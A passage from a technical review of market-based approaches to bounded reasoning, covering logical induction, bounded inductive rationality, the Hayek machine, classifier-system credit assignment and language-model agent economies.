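where V* is the highest average reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. Suppose arm A pays an average of between 0.4 and 0.9, and arm B between 0.5 and 0.6. B guarantees the most, so V* is 0.5. A learner that earns 45 in 100 rounds has a regret of 5. One that earns 70 because the adversary was lenient has a regret of −20.

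Kosoy and Pathak first describe a simple learner that plays the same arm for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. It keeps a record of which average outcomes seem possible for each arm, and expands the record whenever a new average falls outside it. If the record includes no possible outcome for some arm, the learner tries that arm. Otherwise, it picks the arm with the best worst case according to the record. Each expansion increases the record's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of expansions grows only logarithmically with the length of a block. The learner's regret grows roughly as T<sup>2/3</sup>.

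The main theorem describes a better learner, which runs in polynomial time and whose regret grows roughly as the square root of T, the number of rounds. When T increases a hundredfold, total regret increases about tenfold, so regret per round falls to about a tenth. Apart from logarithmic factors, no learner can achieve slower growth.

The theorem applies when the arms and outcomes are points in a ball, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. Actions have no lasting consequences, so the learner can't fall into a trap, and it has no programs to run. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard. Hypotheses about what programs do will usually be much less regular than linear constraints, so an efficient metacognitive agent would have to rely on some other structure, perhaps the kind that string machines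 are meant to capture.

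## Theory: markets in which hypotheses bid

Kosoy's metacognitive agent would use a single learning algorithm to find patterns in what programs do. A market instead divides this work among many small programs. Each program bets on its own way of reasoning, and those that keep losing run out of money and stop affecting the result. This suits a bounded reasoner because no part of the system has to identify reliable reasoning in advance. Each program can be fast and specialise in a single pattern.

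There are two main theories of this kind. In logical induction, the market produces beliefs about mathematics. In bounded inductive rationality, it makes choices.

### Prices as probabilities

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a stock market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70 per cent. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The prices should become accurate well before the proofs appear.

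Standard probability theory doesn't allow such prices. It requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, this follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

The traditional argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a logical fact that the bettor doesn't can also make a Dutch book against them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) therefore keeps the argument but limits the bookmakers' computing power.

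Each of these limited bookmakers, or traders, is a program whose running time on day n can grow only polynomially with n. Each day it produces a strategy for buying and selling shares at that day's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true and false to sentences that fits everything proved so far. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader can exploit it.

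Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked only $10 and gains 50 cents every day from then on, so the market fails the criterion.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the theorem prover has shown that at least one of two sentences is true, but nobody can prove either one separately. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5. The shares are worth at least $10 together, whichever sentence is true. A trader can correct inconsistent prices this way without understanding what the sentences are about.

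### Setting the prices

The traders' orders depend on the prices, but the prices must also take account of the orders. This can be a problem for a sentence such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Traders want to buy at 49 cents, because the sentence is then true, and to sell at 50 cents, because it is then false. If they switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price will satisfy them.

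Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. The price of the troublesome sentence settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can profit from guessing whether it is above or below.

Their algorithm has three parts:

- The budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than a fixed amount.
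- The trading firm combines these traders into one large trader. It gives each a fixed weight and adds more traders every day.
- The market maker looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. The most the firm can gain on day n is 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars, so it can never gain more than $1 in total.

For example, suppose the firm has two traders and the price of a sentence is p dollars. One trader, with a weight of 1/2, orders 0.8 − p shares. The other, with a weight of 1/4, orders 0.4 − p shares, where a negative number means selling. Their weighted orders cancel when p is about 0.67, so the market maker chooses that price. If the second trader keeps losing on such sentences, it will eventually use up its budget, and the price will move to 0.8.

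The traders' budgets limit their combined weighted losses to $2. Since the firm can't gain more than $1, no trader's weighted gain can exceed $3. For example, a trader with a weight of 1/1,024 can never gain more than $3,072. Every efficient trader is in the firm with some weight and a large enough budget, so none can make unlimited gains, and the market meets the criterion.

### Learning ahead of the proofs

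Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve things that a good reasoner about mathematics should do. They designed logical inductors to meet only two, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that the other ten follow. Two of these consequences are especially relevant to reasoning about programs.

First, a logical inductor learns patterns before anyone can prove the individual cases. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. The only way to check the output for input n is to run the program, which might take centuries. From some day onwards, the market on day n will still assign a probability close to 1 to the sentence "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2".

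Otherwise, a trader could make unlimited gains. Whenever the price was below 90 cents, it could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect at least 10 cents in profit, and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

Second, a logical inductor learns to use frequencies when it can't find a better pattern. If no efficient method can predict remote digits of pi, the market learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a particular remote digit is a 7. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could profit by selling shares in many such claims.

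### Kosoy's four criticisms

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares logical induction with the metacognitive agent and finds four shortcomings:

1. It is a theory of belief, and guarantees nothing about how well an agent achieves its goals.
2. Its guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful information about speed. It also learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which Kosoy expects to be extremely inefficient. An agent should choose which programs to run.
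3. It isn't concerned with keeping the amount of computation feasible.
4. It doesn't use what it has learned to improve the way it learns.

Garrabrant and his co-authors had acknowledged much of this in 2016. They wrote that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, doesn't make decisions and has poor bounds on its speed, and called the account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Although the traders have to be efficient, the market maker searches for prices by brute force.

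The problem with speed isn't specific to this algorithm. The trader with a weight of 1/1,024 can make its 10-cent profit at most about 30,000 times, but the market can make many more mistakes than that, because the trader has to wait for a proof before it can use its money again.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a deadline by which a logical inductor will be nearly certain of it. Such a program would provide a general test for whether a sentence is provable, and mathematicians have proved that no such test exists. The test would search at the same time for a proof of the sentence and for a price that was still too low after the deadline, and one of these searches would always succeed. There could still be useful deadlines for narrower classes of sentences.

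The fourth criticism needs qualification, because the market does change how much influence each trader has. But the procedure for combining traders and the order in which they join never change. When traders of a certain kind do well, the market doesn't search for more of that kind.

Bounded inductive rationality answers the first criticism and part of the third, but not the other two.

### From beliefs to choices

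An obvious way to turn a logical inductor into an agent is to have it choose the action with the highest expected reward under the market's probabilities, but the agent may then misjudge the actions it doesn't take. If the agent is a deterministic program that chooses A, then "the agent chooses B" is a false mathematical statement, and a logical inductor's estimates of what would follow from a false statement come with few guarantees. The agent might therefore avoid B because of an absurd belief about it, and never find out that the belief is wrong.

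The agent could solve this by occasionally choosing at random. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, don't want to require this, so they base their theory on the rewards an agent actually receives. In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options and gets a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define the rewards that the other options would have given.

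The agent also states an estimate of its reward in each round. Like the agent, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. For example, it might recommend the left lever and promise 0.7. The theory compares the agent with a chosen set of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can run within a certain time.

A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions.

**No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate must not be higher than its average reward:

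```
(1/T) · Σ (estimate_t − reward_t)  ≤  0      in the limit as T grows,

summing over rounds 1 to T
```

**Coverage.** The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have good reason to. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds, and the hypothesis's record on these tests must fall without limit:

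```
record  =  Σ (reward_t − promise_t)         summing over the tests so far
```

Neither condition guarantees much alone. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, however badly it chooses, and it can avoid having to test any hypothesis by always estimating 1, because it then never rejects one. But if some hypothesis reliably promises and earns 0.7, coverage eventually forces the agent's estimate up to at least 0.7. The agent then has to earn at least that much on average to avoid overestimating.

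Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can go wrong if it requires no promises from hypotheses and follows whichever has earned the most in its tests. Suppose each option is a number, and the agent receives the number it chooses. One policy always takes the largest number. Another takes the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one. If the agent happens to test the first policy on the options 0.3 and 0.5, and the second on 0.6 and 0.9, the first earns 0.5 and the second earns 0.6. The second policy is worse, but it earns more here because its test offered larger numbers.

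Promises avoid this problem because each hypothesis has to meet its own promise for that round. The first policy can promise 0.9 when faced with 0.6 and 0.9. An agent that keeps expecting only 0.6 in such rounds would violate coverage, because it would be rejecting a hypothesis that never breaks its promises.

### A sure 0.6 or a digit of pi

Suppose an agent can choose either a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or a reward equal to the 10<sup>100</sup>th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit and choosing it if it is 1, but the calculation is almost certainly impossible in practice. If nobody can predict the digit better than by tossing a coin, the sensible choice is 0.6.

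The theory doesn't settle a single choice like this, because its conditions apply only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore turn it into a sequence. In round t, the agent chooses between the 2<sup>t</sup>th binary digit of pi and a sure payment x, which can change from round to round. Two kinds of hypothesis are enough to determine what the agent must learn:

- One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. It keeps its promise exactly, so its record stays at 0. The agent can reject it only finitely often, which means that its estimate must eventually be at least x in every round.
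- Another always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 0.5, say 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, it earns 0.5 on average, so its record would rise by about 0.01 per test. The agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either, so its estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same is true of 0.499 and so on, which brings the estimate up to 0.5 in the limit.

The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of x and 0.5, and its average reward must match its estimates. If it can't predict the digits, it can earn this much only by choosing the sure payment in almost every round where x is above 0.5 (for example, 0.6), and the digit in almost every round where x is below 0.5.

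A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 1 would always promise more than this agent. But it would lose about 0.5 per test on average, so its record would fall without limit. The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis as long as it continues to test it occasionally.

### The auction

The agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth, which starts at zero.

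1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The highest bidder wins. The agent takes the option it recommends and uses the bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

The following rounds use invented numbers. "Sure" recommends the certain 0.6 and promises 0.6, while "Digit" recommends the digit of pi and promises 1. Sure starts with a wealth of 0.70 and Digit with 0.90, perhaps from earlier rounds. To keep the arithmetic simple, each receives an allowance of 0.01 per round.

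| Round | Sure's bid | Digit's bid | What the agent takes | Reward | Sure's wealth afterwards | Digit's wealth afterwards |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | The digit, which is 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | The digit, which is 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.02 | The sure 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

Digit is lucky in the first round, so it can afford to bid its full promise of 1 in the second. It loses nearly everything in that round and can bid only 0.02 in the third. Sure pays 0.60 and gets 0.60 back, so it can keep winning indefinitely. Digit must save 58 more allowances before it can outbid Sure and be tested again.

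The agent's estimates over the three rounds add up to 2.5, while its rewards add up to 1.6. The difference of 0.9 came out of the hypotheses' wealth. Since no hypothesis can bid more than it has, and all wealth originally comes from allowances and rewards, the agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total of all allowances.

Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited total allowance over time, so that the agent never stops testing it for good. But the combined allowance of all hypotheses, averaged over rounds, must shrink to zero, so that average overestimation does too. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, for example, giving hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n · i<sup>2</sup>) in round n. Under this rule, overestimation averages at most 0.012 per round over the first 1,000 rounds.

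Tests of a bad hypothesis also become rarer. If Digit is hypothesis number 2 and loses everything in round 1,000, it can't outbid Sure until about round 11,000.

### What the theorems guarantee

Oesterheld and colleagues prove five main results.

**The agent is computable.** If a program can list the hypotheses, and each one's running time in round t is at most proportional to some function g(t), the auction can run in time proportional to g(t) · q(t), where q(t) must grow without limit but can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The auction can start with a few hypotheses and add the others gradually.

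**The agent must be slower than its hypotheses.** If an agent were as fast as the hypotheses it covers, one of them could work out which option the agent was about to choose, recommend a different one, and promise 1. It would outpromise the agent forever without being tested, so the agent wouldn't be covering it. The proof requires that the agent keeps facing rounds in which it has at least two options and its own estimate is below 1.

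**The agent gets at least what it could guarantee.** If an efficient hypothesis can identify an option that gives a reward of at least L in each round, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of L in the limit. So nobody can keep extracting money from the agent if it can see that it can walk away.

**The agent values unpredictable options at their average.** Suppose an option's payoffs average 0.5, and nothing with the agent's computing power can pick out rounds in which they average more or less. The agent then learns to earn at least 0.5 on average when this option is available. The theorem applies to digits of pi as well as to dice, provided that the digits are unpredictable in this sense.

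**Two such agents can learn to cooperate.** Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if both betray. If only one betrays, the traitor gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each player can guarantee itself 0.2 by betraying, so by the theorem, such an agent will get at least this much on average in the limit. The theorem also shows that for any outcome that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, such as mutual cooperation, there are two such agents that come arbitrarily close to it.

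The last result shows only that some pairs of agents cooperate. In the proof, the two players cooperate most of the time and coordinate their tests. When one tests a hypothesis that recommends betrayal and promises 0.9, the other betrays too. The first player then receives 0.2 instead of the promised 0.9, which lowers the hypothesis's record and gives the player a reason to keep rejecting it. Two agents that run the auction separately might not coordinate this way.

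The theory can also handle some problems that refer to the agent itself. Suppose one option pays 0.5 and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its own choice and therefore that the other option paid more, so it would want to choose differently, which is a contradiction. An agent that uses the auction instead learns to take the 0.5, because the second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. Its regret is 0.5 per round, since the second option would have paid 1, but no deterministic agent could do better.

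### The costs

All these guarantees on the agent's rewards hold only in the limit. Suppose hypothesis number 100 can earn 0.9 every time, while the best of the others earns 0.6. Hypothesis 100 must save more than 0.6 before it can win an auction, which would take more than 10<sup>2,600</sup> rounds with an allowance of 1/(n · i<sup>2</sup>).

A more generous allowance of 1/(√n · i<sup>2</sup>) also satisfies both requirements and would reduce the wait to about 9 million rounds, but it would raise the limit on overestimation in the first 1,000 rounds from 0.012 to 0.10 per round. The designer therefore has to choose between giving new hypotheses a chance sooner and limiting overestimation more tightly. Kosoy's second criticism applies here almost as much as it does to logical induction.

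The extra running time involves a similar choice. If the auction includes only about log<sub>2</sub> t hypotheses in round t, it considers about 20 after a million rounds, which keeps the computation manageable. But hypothesis number 100 could not join until round 2<sup>100</sup>. This only partly answers Kosoy's third criticism, because an agent whose running time grows slowly can still be impractical.

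The agent is also myopic, meaning it learns to maximise its reward in the present round only. If it can have 0.6 now, or 0.5 now and a better set of options next round, it learns to take the 0.6, because the hypothesis that recommended the other option would get no credit for the next round's rewards.

Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't tell an agent how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing on any given problem, which they say no theory could do. Bounded optimality sets a higher standard, but the designer must then find the best program, which is hard. The auction is a general design that anyone can write down, but an agent that uses it might behave badly for a very long time.

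The new theory also lacks some of the strengths of logical induction. For example, it doesn't require beliefs to become consistent with one another in the limit, as a logical inductor's do. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether they could add such a requirement.

### Is the market a form of meta-reasoning?

Neither market reasons about computation in the full sense, because neither chooses which computations to perform. In the auction, every active hypothesis has to calculate its recommendation and its promise before it can bid, so the agent has done most of its thinking for that round before the auction determines a winner. The auction allocates influence over the choice, not computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly say that their algorithm does nothing like "thinking about what to think about". It can't, for example, concentrate its resources on a conjecture that someone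 urgently wants settled.

The markets monitor reasoning. A hypothesis's wealth records how well its advice has worked, and the agent uses that record to decide which hypothesis to follow next. This meets the minimum standard that Ji, Grossmann and Karimi set for metacognitive monitoring, because the result is available for later control. But the record doesn't show why a hypothesis does well or when it is likely to fail. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that how their inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

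The market replaces one part of meta-reasoning, judging which lines of reasoning to trust. It does this through fixed rules about money, and no part of it examines the reasoning itself. This is evidence that an agent can learn which of its methods are reliable without an explicit overseer. An efficient agent may still need one, since the market may take an astronomical number of rounds to learn.

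A market could ration computation if its options were ways of thinking. In chess, one hypothesis might recommend "search for two seconds, then move" and another "search for ten seconds, then move", with the reward reduced according to the time used. The auction would then learn how long to think without estimating the value of a computation. Each round would have to cover the whole process, from the start of the search to its effect on the game. If each step of thinking were a separate round, the agent's myopia would be a serious problem, because a computation uses time now and brings its benefit later.

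Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a different combination, in which a separate meta-level algorithm allocates computing time using beliefs from the market inside a partly trained logical inductor. When working on a conjecture, the algorithm could use the inductor to identify other statements that are likely to be related, and could sometimes train the inductor further when that is the best use of its time. They describe the idea as purely speculative.

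Another remedy for myopia is to let hypotheses pay one another. In the Hayek machine, the winner of each auction pays the previous winner, so a program can profit from making a later success possible.

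## Experiments: economies of programs

Programmers were building economies of programs long before logical induction and bounded inductive rationality provided a theory of such markets. Programs bought processor time in some of these economies, while in others they bought the right to act next, and the system used their payments to learn which programs were worth keeping.

### Markets for processor time

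*Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) compares biological ecosystems, markets and EURISKO, a program that invented its own rules of thumb, as ways to evolve software more capable than anything people could design directly. A companion paper proposes "agoric" systems (from the Greek for marketplace), in which programs would buy and sell processor time, storage and services.

In 1992, Carl Waldspurger and colleagues described Spawn, a working market of this kind that they had built. Idle workstations on a network auctioned slices of their time, and programs bid for those slices with money from the programs' users. When several large simulations competed, each one's share of the processors roughly followed its share of the money. Spawn could ration computing this way because users had already decided how much each program mattered.

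In 1997 Bernardo Huberman, Rajan Lukose and Tad Hogg applied the idea of an investment portfolio to search programs. Many of these programs make random choices, so they finish quickly on some runs and very slowly on others. Suppose a program takes 1 minute on 80 per cent of runs and 100 minutes on the rest, for an average of 20.8 minutes. If two independent copies share a processor, each runs at half speed. One of them will finish in 2 minutes unless both are slow. That happens 4 per cent of the time, and the search then takes 200 minutes, so the average falls to 9.9 minutes.

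Huberman, Lukose and Hogg tested portfolios on graph colouring, where a program must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Some portfolios had a lower average running time and less variation than a single program. The method requires no reasoning during the run, because the designer can choose the portfolio beforehand from records of earlier runs.

### The bucket brigade

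When many small programs contribute to a success, neither Spawn nor a portfolio can assign credit among them. John Holland tried to solve this problem in the 1980s with classifier systems. A classifier is a rule with a condition and a message it can post when the condition holds, and some messages cause actions in the world. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) explains Holland's payment scheme, the bucket brigade. Rules whose conditions hold bid for the right to post, and the winners pay their bids to the rules that were active one step earlier.

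Suppose rule A makes a robot fetch a key, rule B makes it unlock a door, and rule C makes it pick up a parcel, which earns a reward of 100. Each rule starts with 100 and always bids a fifth of its wealth. A pays the system, B pays A, and C pays B.

| Run | A's bid | B's bid | C's bid | A's wealth afterwards | B's wealth afterwards | C's wealth afterwards |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 180 |
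| 2 | 20 | 20 | 36 | 100 | 116 | 244 |
| 3 | 20 | 23.2 | 48.8 | 103.2 | 141.6 | 295.2 |

C profits from the first run, B from the second and A only from the third. If the runs continue, all three bids approach 100. Each rule eventually gets credit for its part in the success, although none contains any information about the others. But the effect of a reward moves back only one step per run, so long chains learn slowly.

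Baum and Durdanovic (2000) report in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that, in practice, classifier systems rarely kept a stable chain of more than a few rules. They blame the lack of clear ownership. Many rules are active at once and usually share the reward, so a rule can make money by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action did harm. Kwee and colleagues add that Holland's rules allowed money to be created from nothing, which could cause inflation.

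Many sensible programs are also unstable in this language, because a rule stays solvent only if the next rule usually bids more than it did. Someone who writes rules by hand will naturally give urgent rules high bids. Less urgent rules, with lower bids, often run next, so the urgent rules go broke.

In 1987, Schmidhuber had proposed a related system in which agents could build, connect and modify other agents. It conserved money, but agents could still take money from one another and use it in ways that didn't help the system.

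### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum named his system after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people use knowledge that no central planner could collect. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) describes how the system's prices come to estimate the future reward from using each agent. Because of these prices, the agent with the highest estimate acts next, and a new agent can enter only if its expected utility is greater than that of its direct competitors.

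In Baum and Durdanovic's version, the agents are short programs that start out as random code. The economy has these rules:

1. Each agent simulates its program on the current state of the world and estimates how valuable the result would be. It bids this estimate, or all its wealth if it has less.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and becomes the owner of the world. Only the owner can act, and it collects any reward.
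3. The owner receives the winning bid in the next auction. It can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which is free because it would be paying itself.
4. An agent that has become rich enough creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy some starting capital, and takes about a tenth of its profits.
5. If an agent's wealth falls below its starting capital, the system removes it and returns the remaining money to its creator.
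6. Every agent pays a very small tax on each instruction it executes.

Agents can only pass money to one another, so a group of them can get richer only by earning more from the world. Suppose an agent reliably reaches a state that the next agent will buy for 60, and it bids almost 60 for the chance to act. A newcomer that reaches a state worth 55 would have to bid about 60 to win and would lose about 5 each time, while one that reaches a state worth 75 could bid 61 and make 14. Prices therefore keep out agents that would make the system worse, as long as bids are accurate, and agents that bid inaccurately tend to go broke.

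### Blocks World

Baum and Durdanovic tested the economy on a puzzle called Blocks World. One stack of coloured blocks serves as a template, and three other stacks hold the same blocks arranged at random. The agents must copy the template onto one of these three stacks by moving one block at a time, then declare that they have finished. A correct copy earns a reward equal to its height, and anything else earns nothing.

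In some runs the agents could use a function called NumCorrect, which counts how many blocks at the bottom of the copy are already right. The table compares the economy with other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried.

| Method | With NumCorrect | Without NumCorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek machine | Nearly all 100-block problems; almost 90% of 200-block problems in the best run | About 50 blocks |
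| Neural network that learns to evaluate positions | About 8 blocks | 4 blocks |
| Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs | At best 70% of 3-block and 30% of 4-block problems | – |

The neural network had an easier version of the puzzle, in which it didn't have to recognise when it had finished. Baum and Durdanovic ran all the comparisons themselves, and a specialist in a competing method might have got better results from it. But tuning alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

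NumCorrect also gave the system much of the insight it needed. When Baum and Durdanovic removed it but added an instruction that chooses randomly between two pieces of code, the economy consistently discovered NumCorrect. This version ran far more slowly than the built-in one, so after a week the economy could consistently solve only 20-block problems.

With NumCorrect, the economy evolved a division of labour. About a thousand "stackers" added blocks to the copy in different ways. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks, and "closers" declared the problem finished. Most bids rose with the number of correct blocks. When a wrong block lay near the bottom, the other agents bid low and a cleaner won. Once the wrong blocks were gone, the stacker that would make the most progress usually won. Hundreds of agents could act in turn on a single problem, although the reward came only at the end.

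The economy did less well on Rubik's cube and Rush Hour. On Rubik's cube, one run learned to solve 80 per cent of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40 per cent of those scrambled with 30, but every version stopped improving after a few days. As the cube gets closer to solved, it takes longer and longer sequences of moves to make progress without undoing earlier work, and random mutation almost never finds them. On Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of a jam, the economy solved 15 of the 40 commercial problems across all its runs and nine in its best run, while genetic programming solved none.

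### Breaking the rules

Baum and Durdanovic also tested what happens without some of the rules.

- **Property rights.** They chose the winner at random, with higher bids more likely to win, as some researchers had recommended for classifier systems. The economy never got beyond six-block problems, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.
- **Conservation of money.** When new agents brought in money from outside, or a bug let agents create it, the agents quickly evolved to exploit this source and stopped cooperating on the puzzle.
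- **The tax on computing.** A tax of more than about 0.00001 per instruction drained money too fast, and the economy collapsed into essentially random agents.

These tests are good evidence that the ownership and payment rules produced the cooperation, since the agents' programming language and puzzles stayed the same. They also show how fragile the system was. The tax is the only rule that charges agents for computation, and Baum and Durdanovic had to keep it very small.

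### Agents that create agents

In another version of the Hayek machine, some agents created other agents instead of bidding for the world. They wrote new agents, or found and replaced a pattern in an existing agent's code, and then received a share of the new agent's profits. They could also create other creators. Baum and Durdanovic hoped that the economy would learn to make good agents, which would be a form of meta-learning.

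They compared this version with a control that replaced whatever the creators wrote with random mutations. After a week, the version with working creators performed 30 to 50 per cent better, so the creators had learned something useful. But searching for patterns took a lot of computing time, and the system did no better than the simpler economy without creators.

The control shows that the creators' work was better than chance, but comparison with the simpler economy shows that it was not worthwhile on these problems. Baum and Durdanovic concluded that their technique was probably impractical, though a better language for creators or harder problems might change this.

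### Adding a memory

Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version, Hayek4, whose agents had reportedly evolved a small set of rules that could copy a stack of any height, but they found this result hard to reproduce. When they put in five such rules by hand, the system worked reliably and reached a stack height of 30 within 1,000 problems. When they also let agents create new agents, learning became much slower, probably because the new agents kept winning auctions and interrupting the good rules. Without any rules supplied at the start, the system usually got stuck at a height of five.

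Their version differed from the original in several ways, such as allowing each agent only one rule and giving the same reward for every stack. The failure therefore suggests that the method depended on details that were hard to get right, but it doesn't show that the original result was wrong.

Kwee and colleagues had more success with a small maze that requires memory. The food is in the middle, and the starting point is on the left or the right. Each route passes a spot that looks identical to one on the other route, but the correct turn is east when coming from the left and west when coming from the right. They added a single bit of memory that agents could read or write. After about 1,000 attempts, the economy could solve the maze from both sides. The population had grown to 1,000 or more at times, but only eight agents remained, including some whose only action was to set the bit. These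 agents changed nothing in the maze, but earned money because the next agent would pay for a correctly set bit.

### When honest bids lead to the best policy

Nobody had yet proved that such payments would lead the whole system to act well. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) gave a proof by switching to a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If winning is worth 8 to an agent, bidding 9 instead of 8 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 8 and 9, and then the agent pays more than winning is worth. If it bids 7, it misses a profit whenever the highest rival bid is between 7 and 8. The agent therefore does best by bidding exactly 8, whatever the others bid.

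Chang and colleagues first assume that an agent's value for winning equals the total reward the system can expect if that agent acts now and the best agents act afterwards. Honest bids then always give control to the right agent, so the whole system follows the best policy. But an agent would have to know the long-term value of its action already, which is what the system is supposed to learn. They therefore let agents sell their results to one another:

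```
profit of winner  =  reward now
                     +  γ · (highest bid at the next step)
                     −  (second-highest bid now)
```

Here γ is a number of at most 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The guarantee is now weaker, because an agent's best bid depends on what later agents will bid. If all the others bid the true long-term values, no agent can gain by bidding anything else. This is a Nash equilibrium, but there may be worse ones, for example when all the bids are inflated.

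The formula also creates money. If the next two bids are 8 and 6, the winner pays 6 but the previous owner receives 8 (with γ at 1). Chang and colleagues fix this by giving every agent a clone with the same abilities. The clone also bids 8, so the second-highest bid equals the highest. In their experiments, the version that conserved money performed best, which agrees with what Baum and Durdanovic found when they broke conservation of money. Chang and colleagues also found evidence that the separate agents transferred to new tasks more efficiently than a single learner.

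The theorem describes bids that the agents have no reason to change, but it doesn't cover how long the agents would take to find those bids. It also takes the set of agents as given, so if no agent can do what a task requires, honest bidding won't produce one that can.

### Deep and wide markets

In all these systems, one agent at a time buys the whole world. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, call this a deep market, because a single good passes through a sequence of owners. They propose a wide market, which divides the world into many goods. An agent that makes steel would buy iron ore without having to value everything else, and many agents could work at the same time.

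Wide markets raise two new problems. An auction can no longer set the prices, because an agent may want one good only if it can also get another, and finding prices that balance supply and demand is often computationally intractable. It is also unclear how to divide a world that the agents can only partly observe. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume that some method can solve the first problem and leave both for later work.

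Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that markets could match the amount of computation to the problem. An ordinary neural network takes the same number of steps for every input, while a chain of trades can be short for an easy problem and long for a hard one. They prove that a deep market can carry out the same calculation as a standard neural network, so markets are at least as expressive. But a market would learn in a different way, and the proof doesn't show that it would learn equally well. They acknowledge that trying out many simple agents is less efficient than the usual training method, which calculates how to improve every weight. They report no experiments, but suggest building markets out of language models, where each agent would add a step to a chain of reasoning.

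### Economy of Minds

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built such a market in *Economy of Minds*. Every agent uses the same language model, whose weights never change. The agents differ only in their prompts, which set out when to act and what to do. Each agent also has a fixed bid and some wealth.

At each step of a task:

1. Every agent reads the current state of the work and decides whether its wake-up condition holds.
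2. Among those that wake, the one with the highest bid wins. It pays its bid to the previous winner, or to the "house" if it is the first.
3. The winner acts, for example by writing the next step of a solution or calling a search tool.

The last agent to act receives the reward for the finished task. All agents periodically pay rent, and the system removes those that have run out of money. A language model then writes new prompts by varying those of rich agents, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation, or by correcting those of failed agents, which they call exploration.

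When a new agent first wakes, it bids slightly more than the highest competing bid, so the system tests every new agent at least once. After that, its bid never changes. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose bids, giving all agents the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth, but these fixed bids worked best.

Fixed bids can still come to reflect the value of acting. Suppose the right to act is worth 10 and the current winner bids 6. A newcomer that bids 6.5 takes over and makes up to 3.5 each time. Later newcomers bid more, until one bids over 10 and goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up just below the value of the best available agent. The proof assumes that the same situations recur with stable payoffs and that good new agents keep appearing. When a language model writes the prompts, the second condition seems plausible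 on some tasks but is not guaranteed.

### Results in five domains

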